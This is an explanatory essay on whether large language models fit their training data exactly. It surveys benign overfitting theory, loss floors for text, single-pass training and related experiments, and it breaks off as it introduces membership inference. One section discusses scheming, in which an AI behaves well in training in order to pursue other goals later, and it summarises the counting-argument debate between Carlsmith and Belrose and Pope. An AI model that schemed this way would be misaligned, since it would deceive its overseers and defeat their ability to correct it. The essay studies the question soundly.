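# Do frontier language models fit their training data exactly?

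## What interpolation means for a language model

In statistics and machine learning, a model interpolates its training data when it fits every training example exactly, noise included. In repeated experiments, neural networks have done this and still predicted new data well, which is usually called benign overfitting. The results were surprising because textbooks had long treated an exact fit as a warning that a model flexible enough to reproduce the noise in its training sample would do badly on new data. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) review the experiments in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* and conclude that classical learning theory cannot explain these results.

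This result may not apply to large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots. Aitchison (2024), in *Why you don't overfit, and don't need Bayes*, says that developers often have only enough computing power for one pass over their text, and that overfitting is not to be expected at all in that situation. *Beyond Temperature* (2026) does apply the result to these models. It cites them as a leading case against the textbook warning and uses benign overfitting to explain why models with near-zero training loss can still write varied text.

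Both descriptions could be right about different stages of training. But evidence about exactly fitted models is relevant to a language model only if that model fits its data exactly, and checking this requires a definition of exact fit that works for text.

### Predicting the next token

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far (the context), it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine those probabilities, to lower the cross-entropy loss. For a single token, this loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, measured in nats. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, a probability of one half gives 0.693, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. The training loss is the average over all training tokens.

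Developers train language models in stages. The first and by far the largest is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a much smaller dataset, such as example questions with good answers. An epoch is one pass over a dataset. Developers mix many sources and may repeat some more than others, so a number of epochs is hard to interpret without knowing whether it refers to the whole mixture or to one source. Held-out loss is the average loss on text that developers drew from the same source as the training data but kept out of training.

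### Exact fit, correct predictions and harm

A language model interpolates its training set when its training loss is at the lowest attainable value, which for real text is zero or close to it. Near-interpolation means that the training loss is close to that minimum and the model predicts almost every training token correctly. The looser term is needed because no trained model quite reaches the minimum. Thrampoulidis (2024) explains in *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-Token Prediction in Linear Models* that the function that turns a model's scores into probabilities never outputs an exact zero, so the model always assigns some probability to tokens that never followed the context in the training set. The loss approaches its minimum only as the weights grow without limit.

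The interpolation threshold is the smallest size at which a model can fit its training set exactly. One can cross it by enlarging the model or shrinking the dataset, so a model far below the threshold for its pretraining text may be far above it for a small fine-tuning set.

Much of the literature on exact fitting concerns classifiers, where "zero training error" often means something weaker than zero loss. Sterkenburg and colleagues define a classifier's empirical error as the share of training examples it gets wrong. A language model is correct in this sense when it gives the right token the highest probability, and its token accuracy is the share of training tokens for which it does so. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 0.6 has a token accuracy of 100 percent but a loss of 0.51 nats. Cross-entropy training continues past this point. *Information-Theoretic Analysis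 of Next-Token Prediction under Markovian Data* (2026) contrasts cross-entropy training, which keeps widening the gap between the top two tokens, with training on a margin loss, which stops widening it once it reaches a set size. A model can therefore reach zero error long before zero loss, and a theorem about one may not apply to the other.

Whether a model fits its training data exactly is a separate question from whether it predicts new data poorly. Curth (2024), in *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well*, points out that even the 2020 paper by Peter Bartlett and colleagues that named benign overfitting never precisely defines overfitting, and that the literature uses the word interchangeably with interpolation. In ordinary statistical usage, overfitting implies harm, with prediction error well above training error. Overfitting in that sense cannot be benign,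 and Curth prefers "benign interpolation", as do Sterkenburg and colleagues. Others still call an exact fit overfitting. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) does so whenever the data are noisy enough that even the best possible predictor makes errors, however well the fitted model performs on new data.

The dispute is only about words, but ignoring it leads to two bad inferences. An exact fit does not show that a model will predict poorly on new data. A rule that copies the label of the nearest training example makes no training errors, and *Interpolation in Statistical Learning, or, Memorizing the Training Data* (2024) restates the classical result that, under some smoothness assumptions, the rule's long-run risk is at most twice that of the best possible rule. Good performance on new text also does not show that a language model has fitted its training text exactly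 without harm, because the model may not have fitted it exactly.

### The loss floor from repeated contexts

In image classification each picture has one label, so a perfect classifier can bring its training loss as near to zero as it likes. Text is different, because the same context can occur several times with different continuations. Madden, Fox and Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Next-token prediction capacity*, give the example of "I like", after which either "dogs" or "cats" may come. They define an exact fit accordingly. List the distinct contexts in the corpus, and for each one record how often each token follows it. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal these recorded frequencies for every context, and nothing can push it lower. In symbols, with $\hat p$ for the recorded frequencies and $q$ for the model's probabilities,

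$$\text{training loss} = H(\hat p) + \mathrm{KL}(\hat p \,\|\, q).$$

The first term is the entropy of the next token given its context, computed from the training set's token counts, so it doesn't depend on the model. The second term measures how far the model's probabilities are from the frequencies in the training set, and it is never negative.

Say that "I like" occurs four times in a training set, with "dogs" next on three occasions and "cats" on one. The best a model can do is to give "dogs" 0.75 and "cats" 0.25, and its average loss over the four occurrences is then

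$$-0.75 \ln 0.75 - 0.25 \ln 0.25 = 0.562 \text{ nats}.$$

An even split between the two words gives a loss of 0.693. Assigning 0.99 to "dogs" and 0.01 to "cats" raises the loss to 1.16, because the one occurrence of "cats" is then heavily penalized. Token accuracy is also limited here, to at most 75 percent. An exact fit for this context means matching the word frequencies, which gives a loss of 0.562. This is as complete a fit as a loss of zero would be for a context always followed by the same word.

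How much this matters for a whole corpus depends on how often contexts recur. Thrampoulidis calls the extreme case, in which every context has a single continuation, "essentially improbable" in practical language modeling. Taken literally, that is correct, because every document starts from the same empty context and many share their opening words. But a token's context is everything before it in the passage, and long stretches of text hardly ever recur by chance.

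In *Infini-gram* (2024), Liu, Min and colleagues took each token in a sample of held-out documents and found the longest run of tokens immediately before it that also occurs in 360 billion tokens of the Pile, a public collection of text for training language models. The median run was only six tokens long, and the mean was about eight. They had first removed training documents that overlapped heavily with the held-out ones, so copied text was rarer than in a raw web crawl. For more than half of the held-out tokens, the longest matching run was followed by only one distinct token in the entire collection. In smaller corpora, even shorter sequences are often new. *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021) reports that 31 percent of the three-word sequences in the test text of Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, never occur in its training text.

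A short calculation gives an upper bound on this floor. If a corpus is cut into $N$ passages of equal length and each context reaches back to the start of its passage, a model at the floor gives each passage a total probability equal to that passage's share of the corpus. Its loss summed over a passage therefore averages at most $\ln N$ nats, the information needed to identify one passage among $N$. Once the opening tokens identify the passage, every later token is certain. The Pile's 360 billion tokens make about 350 million passages of 1,024 tokens. The natural logarithm of 350 million is 19.7, so the floor is no more than 0.02 nats per token. Exact duplicates lower this figure further because they leave fewer distinct passages to tell apart.

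So for a real corpus with long contexts, the training floor is near zero, and exceptions like "I like" barely affect the average. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) sets the floor for held-out loss at the true entropy of the next token given its context, which is a property of the language and not of any training set. That entropy falls as the context grows but does not reach zero, because writers have real choices. Thrampoulidis gives the example "She is excellent at her role as a", which could reasonably continue with "doctor" or "lawyer". If the passage containing this context occurs once in the training data, with "doctor", an interpolating model gives "doctor" a probability close to 1, which a statistician would call fitting noise.

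If that exact context appears again with a new continuation, the model's certainty will often be misplaced. Curth makes the general point for regression, where an interpolating model cannot be benign at inputs that recur with new, noisy outcomes. Interpolation can therefore be benign for text only in contexts that were not in the training data, which include most contexts in new text.

### Four signs of an exact fit

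Outsiders rarely have access to both a frontier model and its training set, so the evidence on exact fitting is mostly indirect. It comes in four forms: training loss and token accuracy, the difference in performance between seen and unseen text, the model's capacity compared with the amount of training data, and the reproduction of particular training passages.

Training loss, reported with token accuracy, is the measure closest to the definition of interpolation. But a published training curve may not measure the fit to text the model has already seen. In a single pass, each batch of text is new to the model when its loss is recorded, and Aitchison shows that this loss is an unbiased estimate of the loss on unseen text. Measuring how well the finished model fits its training set requires running it over that text again. An average loss can also hide exact fitting on some tokens. A model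 that fits 5 percent of its tokens perfectly and has a loss of 2 nats on the rest has an average loss of 1.9 nats. Moderate token accuracy is easy to achieve. Liu and colleagues' lookup method, which only counts what followed the longest matching run of tokens, gave most of its probability to the actual next token for 47 percent of the tokens in held-out text.

Comparing a model's loss on training text with its loss on held-out text controls for how easy the text is to predict. If the data is noisy, a gap near zero between the two losses also rules out interpolation. An interpolating model has almost no training loss, but its held-out loss cannot fall below the entropy of the language, so the gap must be at least roughly as large as that entropy. Sterkenburg and colleagues give the same argument for classification error. The two samples must be comparable, because copies of training passages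 in the held-out text shrink the gap, and held-out text from a harder source widens it. A positive gap shows that the model has fit some of the noise, but not that it interpolates.

The gap can even be negative. In *The Fourth Quadrant*, Ranade and Sahai (2026) construct a linear regression problem in which one pass of gradient descent predicts new data well but fits the training examples worse than a predictor that always outputs zero. In one of their settings, the best predictor of this kind needs about 15 examples to match the test error that an interpolating model reaches with 500. The problem is deliberately artificial and is not evidence that language models behave this way, but it shows that low held-out loss does not guarantee a close fit to the training data.

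A model's capacity is the largest amount of information about a dataset that it can store in its parameters, and it cannot interpolate a dataset that requires more. According to *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026), a model that interpolates $n$ examples must in the limit store $n$ times the conditional entropy of the labels, however well or badly it predicts on new inputs. Applied loosely to text (tokens in a passage are not independent examples), this means that a trillion tokens with one unpredictable bit each would require a trillion bits of storage. A model with enough capacity may still not interpolate, because training may stop long before that capacity is used. Parameter counts can also make a model's limit look lower than it is. Madden and colleagues prove that a model with $k$ parameters and a vocabulary of $\omega$ tokens can match arbitrary next-token frequencies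 for at most $k/(\omega-1)$ contexts. With a billion parameters and 50,000 tokens, the bound is about 20,000 contexts, a tiny amount of text, but it applies to the worst case, in which every context has its own complicated distribution of continuations. Most real contexts have only one continuation, which takes far less storage.

Verbatim extraction, which means getting a model to output a passage of its training data word for word, gives vivid evidence of memorization and needs no access to the loss. Short matches are weak evidence because some sequences recur by chance. *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* (2024) therefore compares generated text with human text from the Pile's validation set. It also compares it with text written after the Pile's cutoff date, since duplicated documents can make validation text look less novel than it is. A long match is strong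 evidence that the model memorized that passage, but weak evidence about the rest of the training data, because the passage may have occurred thousands of times in the corpus.

Failing to extract a passage also doesn't prove that the model fits it loosely. Interpolation concerns only the model's predictions in contexts from the training set, and freely generated text soon leaves those contexts. A model could therefore interpolate its training data and still be consistent with the finding in *How much do language models copy from their training data?* that sequences of more than six words in generated text are almost always new. Even when the prompt is the correct opening of a passage, whether the model reproduces the rest depends on how tokens are chosen. A model with a loss of 0.01 nats per token on a passage of 1,000 tokens is very close to interpolating it, but sampling from the model's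 probabilities would reproduce the whole passage only about once in 22,000 attempts. If the correct token is the most probable one at every step, always choosing the most probable token would reproduce the passage every time.

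## What the theorems and experiments on benign overfitting assume

Most of what researchers know about models that fit their training data exactly comes from work on image classifiers and linear regression, with only a small part from language models. Whether the results carry over to language models depends on how the experimenters trained their models and what the theorems assume.

### Random labels and double descent

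In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained ordinary image networks on standard image collections after replacing every training label with a random one. The networks fitted the labels almost perfectly, even though there was no relationship between images and labels to learn. *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* notes that this worked even on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labeled photographs, and even with regularization, the usual techniques for discouraging overfitting. With the correct labels, the same networks had low error on both training and test images.

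Sterkenburg and colleagues explain that the networks' success in fitting random labels rules out the easy answer that training only ever reaches a small, simple subset of the functions a large network can represent. Zhang's group also switched off three common regularizers (data augmentation, weight decay and dropout), and test accuracy on correctly labeled images fell only slightly.

Experiments with random labels show how much a network can fit, but not that an exact fit is harmless, since test error on random labels is no better than guessing. The evidence that it can be harmless came from runs in the same paper with only some of the labels corrupted. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) describes networks that reached essentially zero cross-entropy loss on such data and still gave "respectable" predictions. This is an exact fit in the strict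 sense, measured by loss and not only by error rate. But "respectable" is a weaker standard than near-optimal, and later work focused on that difference.

In 2019 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues plotted test error against model size for neural networks, decision trees and ensembles of models. They found a pattern called double descent, in which test error falls at first, rises as models approach the interpolation threshold, and then falls again beyond it, sometimes below its earlier minimum. Alicia Curth and colleagues later argued that for several of these methods the second descent disappears under a better measure of model size. Sterkenburg and colleagues note that Curth and colleagues did not address deep networks.

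Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues (2019) found the same curve in larger networks. In their best-known runs, they trained image networks of many widths for up to 4,000 epochs on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, with 15 percent of the labels deliberately wrong. Test error peaked near the width at which the networks could first fit the training set.

They also trained transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, to translate German into English from either 4,000 or 18,000 sentence pairs. They altered no labels, but a sentence has many acceptable translations, which has much the same effect as noise. Test loss again peaked at an intermediate model size. The peak moved to larger models when there was more data, so at some sizes the models trained on 18,000 pairs did worse than those trained on 4,000. Training lasted 80,000 steps, which would be 20 passes over the smaller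 set even with one sentence pair per step, and real batches hold many pairs. This is suggestive evidence about text, but 18,000 sentence pairs is less text than a large pretraining run now uses in one update step, and the models were trained on the same pairs many times.

### When a perfect linear fit is harmless

Bartlett and colleagues, who named benign overfitting, worked out when it occurs in linear regression. They assume that a response $y$ is a linear function of an input $x$ plus noise with variance at least $\sigma^2$. There are $n$ independent training examples and more parameters than examples, so infinitely many linear rules fit the data exactly. The theorem is about the rule with the smallest norm, or sum of squared coefficients. Gradient descent on squared error converges to this rule when started from zero. The rule's excess risk is how much its expected squared error on new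 data exceeds that of the best linear rule.

Whether the excess risk is small depends on how the variance of the inputs is spread over different directions. Let $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$ be the variances along the principal directions, which are the eigenvalues of the input covariance. Two effective ranks measure how many directions remain after the first $k$:

$$r_k = \frac{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i}{\lambda_{k+1}}, \qquad R_k = \frac{\left(\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i^2}.$$

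If the remaining directions all have equal variance, both ranks equal their number. If a few dominate, both are smaller. Now let $k^*$ be the smallest $k$ for which $r_k$ is at least $bn$, where $b$ is a constant. When $k^*$ is well below $n$, the noise in the training labels adds an excess risk of

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{k^*}{n} + \frac{n}{R_{k^*}}\right),$$

up to constant factors. The first term is the ordinary cost of estimating $k^*$ coefficients from $n$ examples. The second is the cost of fitting the noise exactly, and it is small when the low-variance directions far outnumber the examples. A separate condition protects the signal: $r_0$, which measures the total variance relative to the largest direction, must be small compared with $n$. Overfitting is benign when $r_0/n$, $k^*/n$ and $n/R_{k^*}$ all go to zero.

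A small example with Gaussian inputs shows how the minimum-norm rule fits noise. There are 100 training examples. One direction has variance 1 and carries the signal, with a true coefficient of 1. Another 10,000 directions have variance 0.0001 each and are unrelated to the response. The rule gives the signal direction a coefficient of about 0.99. Small contributions from the other 10,000 directions add up to exactly the remainder of each training label, which is nearly all noise. A new example has a different random pattern in those directions, so the contributions almost cancel, leaving an error with variance of about $0.01\sigma^2$. Error in the estimated signal coefficient adds about another $0.01\sigma^2$. The formula gives the same total, with $k^*=1$ and $R_1=10{,}000$.

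The test error added by fitting the noise depends heavily on the number of small directions. With 200 of them and the same total variance, fitting the noise adds about as much error as the noise variance. With 110, just above the number of examples, it adds about ten times as much, which is a small example of the double-descent peak. Too much variance in the small directions also weakens the fitted signal. If each of the 10,000 has variance 0.1, then $r_0$ is about 1,000, and the signal coefficient shrinks from 0.99 to about 0.09. The small directions can then fit the signal on the training set as easily as they fit the noise, and the part of the signal they fit is missing from predictions on new data.

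These requirements conflict, because the variances have to fall slowly enough to leave many directions with small variance but fast enough to keep the total variance down. In an infinite-dimensional space with a fixed covariance, few decay rates meet both requirements. Bartlett and colleagues find that if the variances fall as $k^{-\alpha}\ln^{-\beta}(k+1)$, overfitting is benign only for $\alpha=1$ and $\beta>1$. The requirements are much easier to meet in a finite-dimensional space whose dimension grows faster than the sample size, where adding the same small variance to every direction is enough.

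The theorem in "Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression" requires the inputs to be a linear transformation of independent components. A very wide neural network can behave almost like a linear model in a huge space of features, and the variances of those features may well fall slowly, but the features don't meet this requirement. The paper calls the extension to deep networks an important open problem.

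### Where an exact fit does harm

Shamir (2022), in *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting*, keeps a similar design, with a few arbitrary input coordinates joined to a very high-dimensional remainder. He drops the assumption that the true relationship is linear, and benign overfitting then generally fails. When an example's high-dimensional part is large, small coefficients on that part are enough to absorb its error, so the example has less influence on the fit. The minimum-norm rule therefore solves a weighted regression, in which each example counts in inverse proportion to the squared length of its high-dimensional part. The weights don't matter in the limit if the linear model is correct, but if it is only an approximation, they generally lead to a different answer from the best linear rule, however much data there is.

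His broader argument concerns loss functions. A rule that fits every training example exactly has zero training loss under squared error, absolute error and many other losses. But the best prediction of a noisy response is its mean under squared error and its median under absolute error. With skewed noise these differ, so one interpolating rule cannot be near-optimal for both. Exact fitting removes the information about which loss the developer cared about, so it can be benign for at most some losses.

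Benign overfitting is easier to obtain in classification. Gradient descent on cross-entropy converges in direction to the max-margin classifier, which separates the training classes by the widest gap. Shamir proves that in his model this classifier behaves on the informative coordinates as if it had minimized a weighted squared hinge loss, a standard stand-in for the error rate. When the clean classes are linearly separable, some positive amount of label noise is harmless for almost any distribution of those coordinates. Under stronger assumptions, such as a mixture of symmetric distributions, any amount of noise short of making the labels useless is harmless.

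These results offer only limited reassurance about language models because they concern error rate, not cross-entropy. Driving the training loss to zero requires the weights to grow without limit, which pushes the probabilities towards 0 and 1. A classifier that is wrong on 5 percent of new examples stays wrong on 5 percent as its weights grow, but its loss on each mistake increases. The loss is 6.9 nats when the right answer had probability 0.001 and 13.8 nats when it had probability 0.000001. Overfitting can therefore be benign when measured by error rate while held-out loss, the usual measure for pretraining, grows without limit.

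In many results, overfitting does some harm but is not ruinous. Neil Mallinar and colleagues (2022), to whom Ranade and Sahai credit the terms, classified overfitting as benign, tempered or catastrophic. As the training set grows, the error of a benign interpolator approaches the lowest possible error. The error of a tempered interpolator settles a finite distance above that minimum. The error of a catastrophic interpolator grows without bound or, in classification, reaches the level of random guessing. The standard tempered case is copying the label of the nearest training example, which, with enough data, gives at most about twice the lowest possible error.

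Under Bartlett and colleagues' formula, the middle class may arise in ordinary conditions. For example, if the variances follow a power law, $\lambda_i = i^{-\alpha}$ with $\alpha > 1$, then $r_k$ is roughly $k/(\alpha-1)$, so $k^*$ grows in proportion to $n$ and the term $k^*/n$ does not approach zero as $n$ grows.

Mallinar and colleagues found the same in practice. Deep networks trained to an exact fit on noisy labels were tempered, while networks stopped before they reached an exact fit were benign, meaning that their predictions came close to the best possible. This considerably weakens the popular version of the result.

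### From two-layer networks to attention

Some theorems cover actual neural networks, but only small ones trained on artificial data. Shamir cites Spencer Frei and colleagues, who in 2022 proved benign overfitting for a two-layer network trained on data from two well-separated clusters. In *Benign Overfitting in Single-Head Attention* (2024), Roey Magen and colleagues study a classifier with one attention head. Attention is the component of a transformer that determines how much weight each token in the context receives. Each input combines a token that carries the class signal with noise, and some of the training labels are wrong. They prove that under suitable conditions, two steps of gradient descent are enough for the model to fit every label, including the wrong ones, and still classify new inputs nearly as well as possible. The most important condition is a large enough signal-to-noise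 ratio.

The mechanism is similar to the one in the linear case. On a mislabeled example, the attention head can attend to the noise, which is unique to that example, while on new inputs it attends to the signal. A similar mechanism could let a large model memorize an odd passage without making its other predictions worse. But the theorem covers only one label per input, one head and a signal contained in a single token. A language model predicts among tens of thousands of possible tokens at every position, using dozens of layers with many heads each, and much of what it has to predict depends on combinations of tokens far apart. The theorem is also about error rate, so it doesn't show what happens to held-out loss.

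The gap had not closed by 2026. In the abstract for a May 2026 lecture, *Modern machine learning methods*, Bartlett (2026) promises results on which solutions gradient methods favor and when those solutions can overfit and still predict well, but makes no claim about language models. Bartlett's new work also still includes a good deal of linear theory. For example, *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2026) compares the risks of several training methods on any linear regression problem in which the linear model is correct.

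### The shared assumptions

The experiments and theorems differ in most of their details, but five conditions recur.

1. Training reuses a fixed sample until the model fits it. Nakkiran's image networks saw each picture up to 4,000 times. In the linear theorems the minimum-norm rule is the end point of the same process, where further passes would change nothing. Wu and colleagues treat gradient descent on a fixed sample and online gradient descent, which uses each example once, as different algorithms with different risks.

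2. The model has enough capacity to fit the sample. In linear regression this means at least as many parameters as examples, and benign overfitting needs many more low-variance directions than examples. The networks in the random-label experiments had far more parameters than training images.

3. The targets contain noise. Without it an exact fit is no puzzle, because the best possible predictor would fit the training data exactly too. Zhang and Nakkiran added noise by changing labels. Text needs no such help, since writers make choices that no context determines.

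4. At convergence, the optimizer favors simple solutions among those that fit. For linear models this is a theorem, with "simple" meaning a small norm or a wide margin. For deep networks it is closer to a hypothesis. Wilson (2025), in *Position*, offers a soft preference for simpler solutions as a unifying explanation of why flexible models generalize. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that no theorem ties the simplicity of an individual model to good generalization, as classical theory does for the simplicity of a whole class of models, so the word "simple" is doing the work of a missing proof.

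5. Test data come from the same distribution as the training data. Bartlett and colleagues and Shamir build this into their definitions of risk, and the image experiments approximate it with a test set from the same source. A benign result is silent about users whose requests look unlike the training text.

A model can meet the second condition without meeting the first, for instance when training uses each example only once. The fourth condition depends on the first, because the minimum-norm and max-margin results describe where training ends if it continues until the data are fitted. A preference for simple functions probably operates long before that point, but showing this would require separate evidence, since the theorems cover only the end point.

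### The argument about AI risk

Evidence of this kind plays a part in a dispute about scheming, in which an AI system behaves well in training in order to pursue other goals later. Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* discusses a counting argument for taking this possibility seriously. According to the argument, many different goals would lead a system to scheme and so score well in training, while a system that scores well without scheming needs fairly specific goals. Because more goals lead to scheming, we should expect training to produce a schemer, other things equal.

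Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply with a parody. A network that generalizes must compute a fairly specific function, while one that merely memorizes can do almost anything on new inputs. There are more functions of the second sort, so training should nearly always produce a memorizer, which it plainly doesn't. Their argument has these steps:

1. The case for scheming relies on the rule that if more of the models that do well in training have a property, training will probably produce a model with that property.
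2. The same rule predicts that networks able to fit their training data will fit it and fail on new data.
3. In fact, networks that fit their training data usually do well on new data.
4. So the rule is unreliable for neural networks, and counting possible schemers gives no evidence that training will produce one.

Whether frontier language models fit their training data exactly bears on premise 3. Belrose and Pope support the premise mainly with small models. One is a network that learned four-digit addition from 992 examples out of 100 million possible pairs of numbers. Another example comes from Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who searched for bad solutions near the good ones. The bad networks they found had near-perfect training accuracy but scored less than 53 percent on test data, where guessing gives 50. Networks trained in the ordinary way also fitted the training data, but scored 98.5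 percent on the test data. This is strong evidence for the premise because both kinds of network fit the training data equally well and differ only in which of the fitting solutions they reached.

But the essay also appeals to deep learning in general, which it says must be strongly biased towards good generalization or it would not be economically useful. The most valuable systems today are language models. If they never fit their pretraining data exactly, their success on new text would still show that they generalize, and would be evidence against the view that large models only memorize. But it would not show that an optimizer finds, among the possible perfect fits, one that generalizes well, which is the kind of evidence Goldstein's experiment supplies.

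Most critics attack premise 2 instead. In the discussion below the essay, Evan Hubinger and others argue that the parody should be based on counting parameter settings rather than functions, because training searches over parameter settings, and many more settings produce a simple function than a complicated one. Counting settings would lead one to expect generalization, so the parody would no longer yield a false prediction. Steven Byrnes adds that counting goals is much the same as weighing them by simplicity, and that a capable schemer would fit the training data whatever its goal, because giving the right answers would serve that goal.

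Another reply is that people who knew nothing about an optimizer's biases were right to worry about overfitting, which was a real problem until engineers solved it. Zhang's results count somewhat against this, since his networks generalized without the usual remedies for overfitting, but they don't rule out that the choices of architecture and optimizer mattered.

A reviewer on the same page defends part of the essay with an experiment by Lauro Langosco and colleagues (2023). They trained a game-playing system to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to go right and ignore the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of training episodes fixed this, although countless stranger rules would also have fitted those episodes. The reviewer adds that this does not make alignment, the task of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, easy. A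 system can generalize well on every test that resembles its training and still behave differently in situations that don't, where the fifth assumption above fails.

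## What a single pass over the data optimizes

The theorems on benign overfitting describe the result of training repeatedly on the same examples. Pretraining often uses each example only once or a few times. Aitchison claims, based on a short derivation, that overfitting should not be expected in a single pass. The derivation shows what single-pass training optimizes, but it does not establish how closely the finished model fits the text it has seen.

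### Fresh examples and repeated ones

Let $w$ be the model's parameters and $Q_w(y\mid x)$ the probability the model gives to token $y$ after context $x$. The derivation compares two losses:

$$\hat L(w) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log Q_w(y_i\mid x_i), \qquad L(w) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\log Q_w(y\mid x)\big].$$

The training loss $\hat L$ is measured on a fixed sample of $N$ examples. The true loss $L$ is the expected loss on a new example from $P$, the process that produces the text, and held-out loss is an estimate of it. The two losses have different minima. $\hat L$ is lowest for a model that interpolates the sample, while $L$ is lowest for a model that gives each token its real frequency under $P$.

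At step $t$ the model has weights $w_t$ and receives a batch of examples it has never seen. Training computes the gradient $g_t$ of the average loss on that batch, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights a little the opposite way. The weights depend on the earlier batches but not on this one. Even with $w_t$ held fixed, the new batch is therefore an ordinary random draw from $P$, and averaging over all the batches that might have come up gives

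$$\mathbb{E}[g_t \mid w_t] = \nabla L(w_t).$$

So each update follows the slope of the true loss, apart from random error. Aitchison concludes that with a small enough learning rate (the size of each step), the weights approach a local minimum of $L$.

The same step in the argument fails on a second pass, because the weights already depend on the examples in the batch. Given those weights, the batch comes from the $N$ stored examples and is no longer a random draw from $P$. The average gradient over those $N$ examples is the gradient of $\hat L$.

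Suppose that "doctor" and "lawyer" follow the earlier example, "She is excellent at her role as a", equally often in the world. A model gives each word a probability of 0.5, and one adjustable number, the log-odds of "doctor", controls the split. The training passage continues with "doctor", and one step with a learning rate of 1 raises that word's probability to 0.62. A fresh example of the context is equally likely to continue with either word, but a "lawyer" example would now change the log-odds more because the model gives "lawyer" a lower probability, so the average update moves the probability of "doctor" back towards 0.5. Training on the same passage again instead always raises that probability, first to 0.71 and then towards 1 with further repeats.

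### The Deep Bootstrap framework

How much this matters for performance on new data is an experimental question. Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2020), in *The Deep Bootstrap Framework*, studied it with image classifiers. They trained each network twice, with the same architecture, optimizer and number of steps. In what they call the Real World, the network reuses a fixed sample. In the Ideal World, every batch is new. They then split the test error of the ordinary network into two parts:

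$$\text{test error}_{\text{real}} = \text{test error}_{\text{ideal}} + \text{bootstrap error}.$$

The bootstrap error is the remaining difference in test error between the two worlds. The usual split of test error into training error plus the gap between training and test error doesn't help with interpolating models, because their training error is zero and the gap therefore equals the test error.

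The Ideal World needs far more images than the CIFAR-10 dataset contains, so Nakkiran and colleagues produced 6 million similar ones with an image generator and labeled them with a classifier that was 98.5 percent accurate. Real World networks trained on 50,000 of these images for up to 100 epochs, stopping early if the training error fell to 1 percent. Ideal World networks made a single pass over as many as 5 million. Test results in the two worlds were very close across a range of standard architectures. They were also often within 3 percent of each other for 500 randomly chosen convolutional networks with between 70,000 and 5.5 million parameters. A second experiment used real photographs of dogs and birds. Real World networks trained on 10,000 images for 120 epochs, while Ideal World networks trained on 155,000 for fewer than eight epochs because there were too few photographs for a single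 pass.

A convolutional network and a more flexible fully connected version of it both fitted 50,000 images almost perfectly, but the convolutional one did much better on new images. The same difference appeared in the Ideal World, where both networks trained on fresh data instead of a fixed sample. On this account, the convolutional network does better because it learns faster from fresh data, and explaining its advantage doesn't require knowing which of the many perfect fits training produced.

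The experiments imply that a language model's low error rate on new data is very weak evidence about whether it has fit its training data exactly, since networks that had nearly done so scored about the same as networks that had seen each image once. Nakkiran and colleagues placed GPT-3 and T5, large language models of the time, firmly among the models too small to fit their training data.

The two worlds had similar error rates and similar "soft error", the probability a network gives to wrong answers. But their test losses diverged drastically, because networks trained to convergence on reused images became overconfident. Heavy reuse of text should therefore show up more readily in held-out loss than in error rate. The bootstrap error was larger with small samples and without data augmentation, and it can be large in linear regression. The main evidence all comes from image classification.

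### What one update leaves behind

An unbiased gradient is a fact about the average over batches the model might have received. The weights respond to the batch it did receive. For plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ and batch size $B$, a first-order calculation gives the average fall in loss after one step:

$$\text{on an example in the batch: } \eta\left(\lVert\nabla L\rVert^2 + \frac{V}{B}\right), \qquad \text{on a new example: } \eta\lVert\nabla L\rVert^2,$$

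where $V$ is the variance of single-example gradients, summed over the parameters. The extra $\eta V/B$ is a fit to the particular text in that batch, and it is positive whenever examples differ. Even ideal single-pass training therefore leaves the model a little better on text it has just seen. In the "doctor" example, the loss on the training passage falls from 0.693 to 0.474 nats, while the expected loss on a fresh continuation rises slightly, to 0.724. The optimizers that developers use for language models rescale the gradient, so the formula is only a rough guide to real training.

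The logged training loss doesn't reflect this effect because it is measured on each batch before the model updates on that batch. For the "doctor" passage, the logged loss is 0.693. During a first pass, the logged loss should therefore match held-out loss, no matter how much of the data the model retains.

In *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025) trained hundreds of models with 111 million to 3.9 billion parameters, then measured each final model's loss on its training batches in their original order. For one 610-million-parameter model, they cut the learning rate to a hundredth of its peak after 70 percent of training. The loss logged during training kept falling after the cut, but the final model did worse on the batches seen after the cut than on those seen just before it, because updates with a tiny learning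 rate barely change the weights.

The final models did about as well on early batches as on unseen validation text. Bergsma and colleagues give two reasons. The optimizer shrinks the weights slightly at each step, so the final weights are in effect a moving average of past updates, with older ones counting less. Later training also moves the weights to values where an old update no longer helps.

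The advantage on retained batches shrank as the number of training tokens per parameter rose (from 20 to 1,280 for the smallest model). Replacing parts of that model with up to 32 "experts", each of which processes only a share of the tokens, increased the advantage. Developers now often build their largest models this way, so the total number of tokens per parameter may be a poor guide to how much such a model retains. However, these curves are averages over whole batches, so they do not show how well a model fits any single passage.

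### Guessing whether a text was in the training set

In membership inference, an attacker scores individual passages and guesses that the high-scoring ones were in the training set. The usual measure of success is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen training passage scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect attack gives 1.

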